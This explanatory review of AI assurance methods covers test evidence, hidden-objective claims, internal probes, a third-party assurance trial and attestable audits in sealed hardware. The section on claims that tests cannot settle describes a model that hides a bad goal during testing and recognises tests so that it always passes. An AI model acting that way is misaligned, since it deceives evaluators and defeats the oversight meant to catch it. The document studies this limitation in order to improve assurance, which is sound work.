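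Repeated testing can also create false confidence. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes one passing run as weak evidence and weeks of high scores across many inputs as strong evidence. That is right only if the inputs are new, because rerunning a fixed test set just shows that the system is stable.

The two approaches can be combined with little overlap. Software can monitor versions and permissions continuously, experts can label a monthly sample, and an outside auditor can examine the whole argument once a year and after major changes.

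### Claims that tests cannot settle

Tests that look only at a model's answers cannot verify some safety claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that recent AI laws and frameworks call for evidence of such claims, for example that a model has no hidden objectives (goals it pursues without revealing them). A model that hides a bad goal during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

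Bayes' rule shows why more tests may not help. Let q be the chance that a model with a hidden goal reveals it in any one test, and assume that a model without one always passes. After n passed tests:

odds of a hidden goal = earlier odds × (1 − q)^n

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 9, a 10% chance. If q is 5%, then 59 passed tests reduce the chance to about 0.5%. If the model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, q is zero, and the chance stays at 10% however many tests it passes.

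Seth and Sankarapu suggest adding evidence from inside the model, such as results from probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal numbers. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But outside assessors rarely get the access that probes need, and they concede that such methods cannot yet close the assurance gap alone. They also checked only four of the 21 laws and frameworks in their survey against the original legal text, so the survey is rougher than it looks, though their argument about hidden goals doesn't depend on it.

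The natural reply for compliance work is that a bank needs to know only how often its checker is wrong about loan files. Seth and Sankarapu accept that ordinary tests are often adequate for narrow claims of this kind. The reply covers less than it seems to, however, as some claims that a bank or regulator might make show:

| Claim | Can tests of the model's answers settle it? |
|---|---|
| The checker misses under 5% of breaches in ordinary corporate files | Yes, if the test files are representative |
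| The checker cannot email customers | No need, because the bank can inspect its permissions |
| The checker works as well in use as it did in the test | Largely, if the test cases look exactly like live ones |
| No wording in an application can persuade the checker to pass a breach | No. Tests can find such wording but can't show that none exists |
| The AI system described in a company's compliance file has no hidden objectives | No. A checker can only confirm that the file contains evidence about it |

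The reply therefore works for the claim that matters most to the bank. It works best when the test uses new applications passing through the live system, because the model then has little to distinguish the test from ordinary work. Old files with confirmed breaches are weaker because their dates could reveal that they are part of a test.

The bank can't support the claim about wording and should replace it with one it can. For example, it could claim that the checker resisted 300 attempts by a team of testers, and that a successful attempt could at worst clear one check on a loan that an officer still has to approve. The second part depends on access controls, so the bank can support it without knowing the model's goals.

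The last row matters to regulators that use models to review companies' AI systems. A model may correctly find that a file contains every required document, and the regulator may then announce that the system is safe. However accurate the model is, a check for required documents is too narrow to support that conclusion.

### An early trial of outside assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests a procedure that outside assessors could use on many kinds of system. The paper uses "audit" for a check of a system's results and "assurance" for a wider examination that includes how people built it. The assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, collects data and documents, and grades each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system then receives one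 of four grades. The lowest means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge, the second that the system falls short of baseline expectations, the third that practice is adequate, and the highest that it is best practice.

The team tried the procedure on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. The other, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The team interviewed 11 people who had worked on or used the systems, and separately asked six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance what they thought of the procedure.

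The interviews showed that the document tool was built because of pressure to be seen using AI, and a designer described the work as "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. An accuracy test would have revealed neither problem. Staff turnover had also erased much of the history, which is a good reason to start assurance early.

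The trial provides little evidence on whether the procedure would catch a checker that makes too many mistakes. Kim and colleagues did not collect data on results, such as the models' measured performance, although judging results is half of the procedure's purpose. An assessor with so little access would arguably have to give the lowest grade. The team also refined the procedure on the first system and interviewed nobody from the communities that the housing tool affected. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped to fund the work. Kim and colleagues fairly describe their evidence as exploratory.

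Its interviews are more useful on what outside assurance needs. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it voluntarily, partly because internal teams know the business better. Two experts wanted assessors to keep working with the developers on improvements. That could produce better systems, but an assessor who recommends a change should not later judge whether it worked. The bank could hire one firm to advise and another to assess.

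The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. To check the loan checker's miss rate, an auditor needs to run the complete system, read the logs and choose the test files, because a bank that picks its own files can make almost any checker look good. The bank can allow all of this without the model supplier's help, but only the supplier can give access to the model's internal numbers.

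Competence is harder to establish. A good assessor of the loan checker has to understand lending, statistics and software, and few people know all three. A firm's reputation doesn't guarantee competence, as Deloitte's report with invented sources showed. Some of the experts in the trial also expected assessors to reach inconsistent judgements. A client could have two assessors examine the same system separately and compare their judgements, or plant a few known faults, such as an out-of-date policy in the document store, and count how many an assessor finds. Kim and colleagues did neither, and trying these tests would be a sensible next step.

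### Proving which model the auditor tested

Even a skilled auditor may be unable to prove that the model behind last month's result is the one that the bank uses today. The supplier does not want to hand over its model, and the auditor does not want to hand over the test, because a supplier that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way around this that uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. It works as follows:

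1. The sealed environment starts up with software that anyone can inspect. The hardware signs a statement that identifies this software, so both sides know what they are dealing with.
2. The supplier sends in its model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted. Only the sealed environment can decrypt them.
3. The environment computes a hash of each, the short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then runs the test and releases only the overall score.
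4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to the two hashes, and the statement goes into a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model in another sealed environment, that environment computes the model's hash again and refuses to run if it differs from the one in the log.

The customer can then verify that the model in use is the one that received the score, without either side revealing its secret. This would solve the problem of suppliers changing a model without renaming it.

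The method is still slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 questions from each of three public tests on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the sealed environment produced under two words or word fragments a second. At that speed, a 2,000-fragment report on a loan file would take about 18 minutes. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that figure is for an ordinary processor, not the sealed version. The paper's listed prices imply about 48 times for the sealed version ($5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 fragments). The team estimates that running it on suitable graphics chips might bring this down to about five times. Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the sealed hardware.

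The signature proves that a particular test gave a particular score, and it would be just as valid if the test's reference labels were wrong. For the loan checker, the hashes would have to cover the prompt, the policy text and the rest of the harness, since these also affect verdicts.

The design also lets a supplier audit a compressed copy of its model and then deploy the full model, with proof that the copy was made from it. This is risky for compliance work. In the team's test of general knowledge, the compressed model in the sealed environment answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though some of that gap came from other differences in the set-up. Even two versions with equal scores can give different answers on many individual files, so a bank should accept proof of an audit only if it covers the exact version that will assess its loans.
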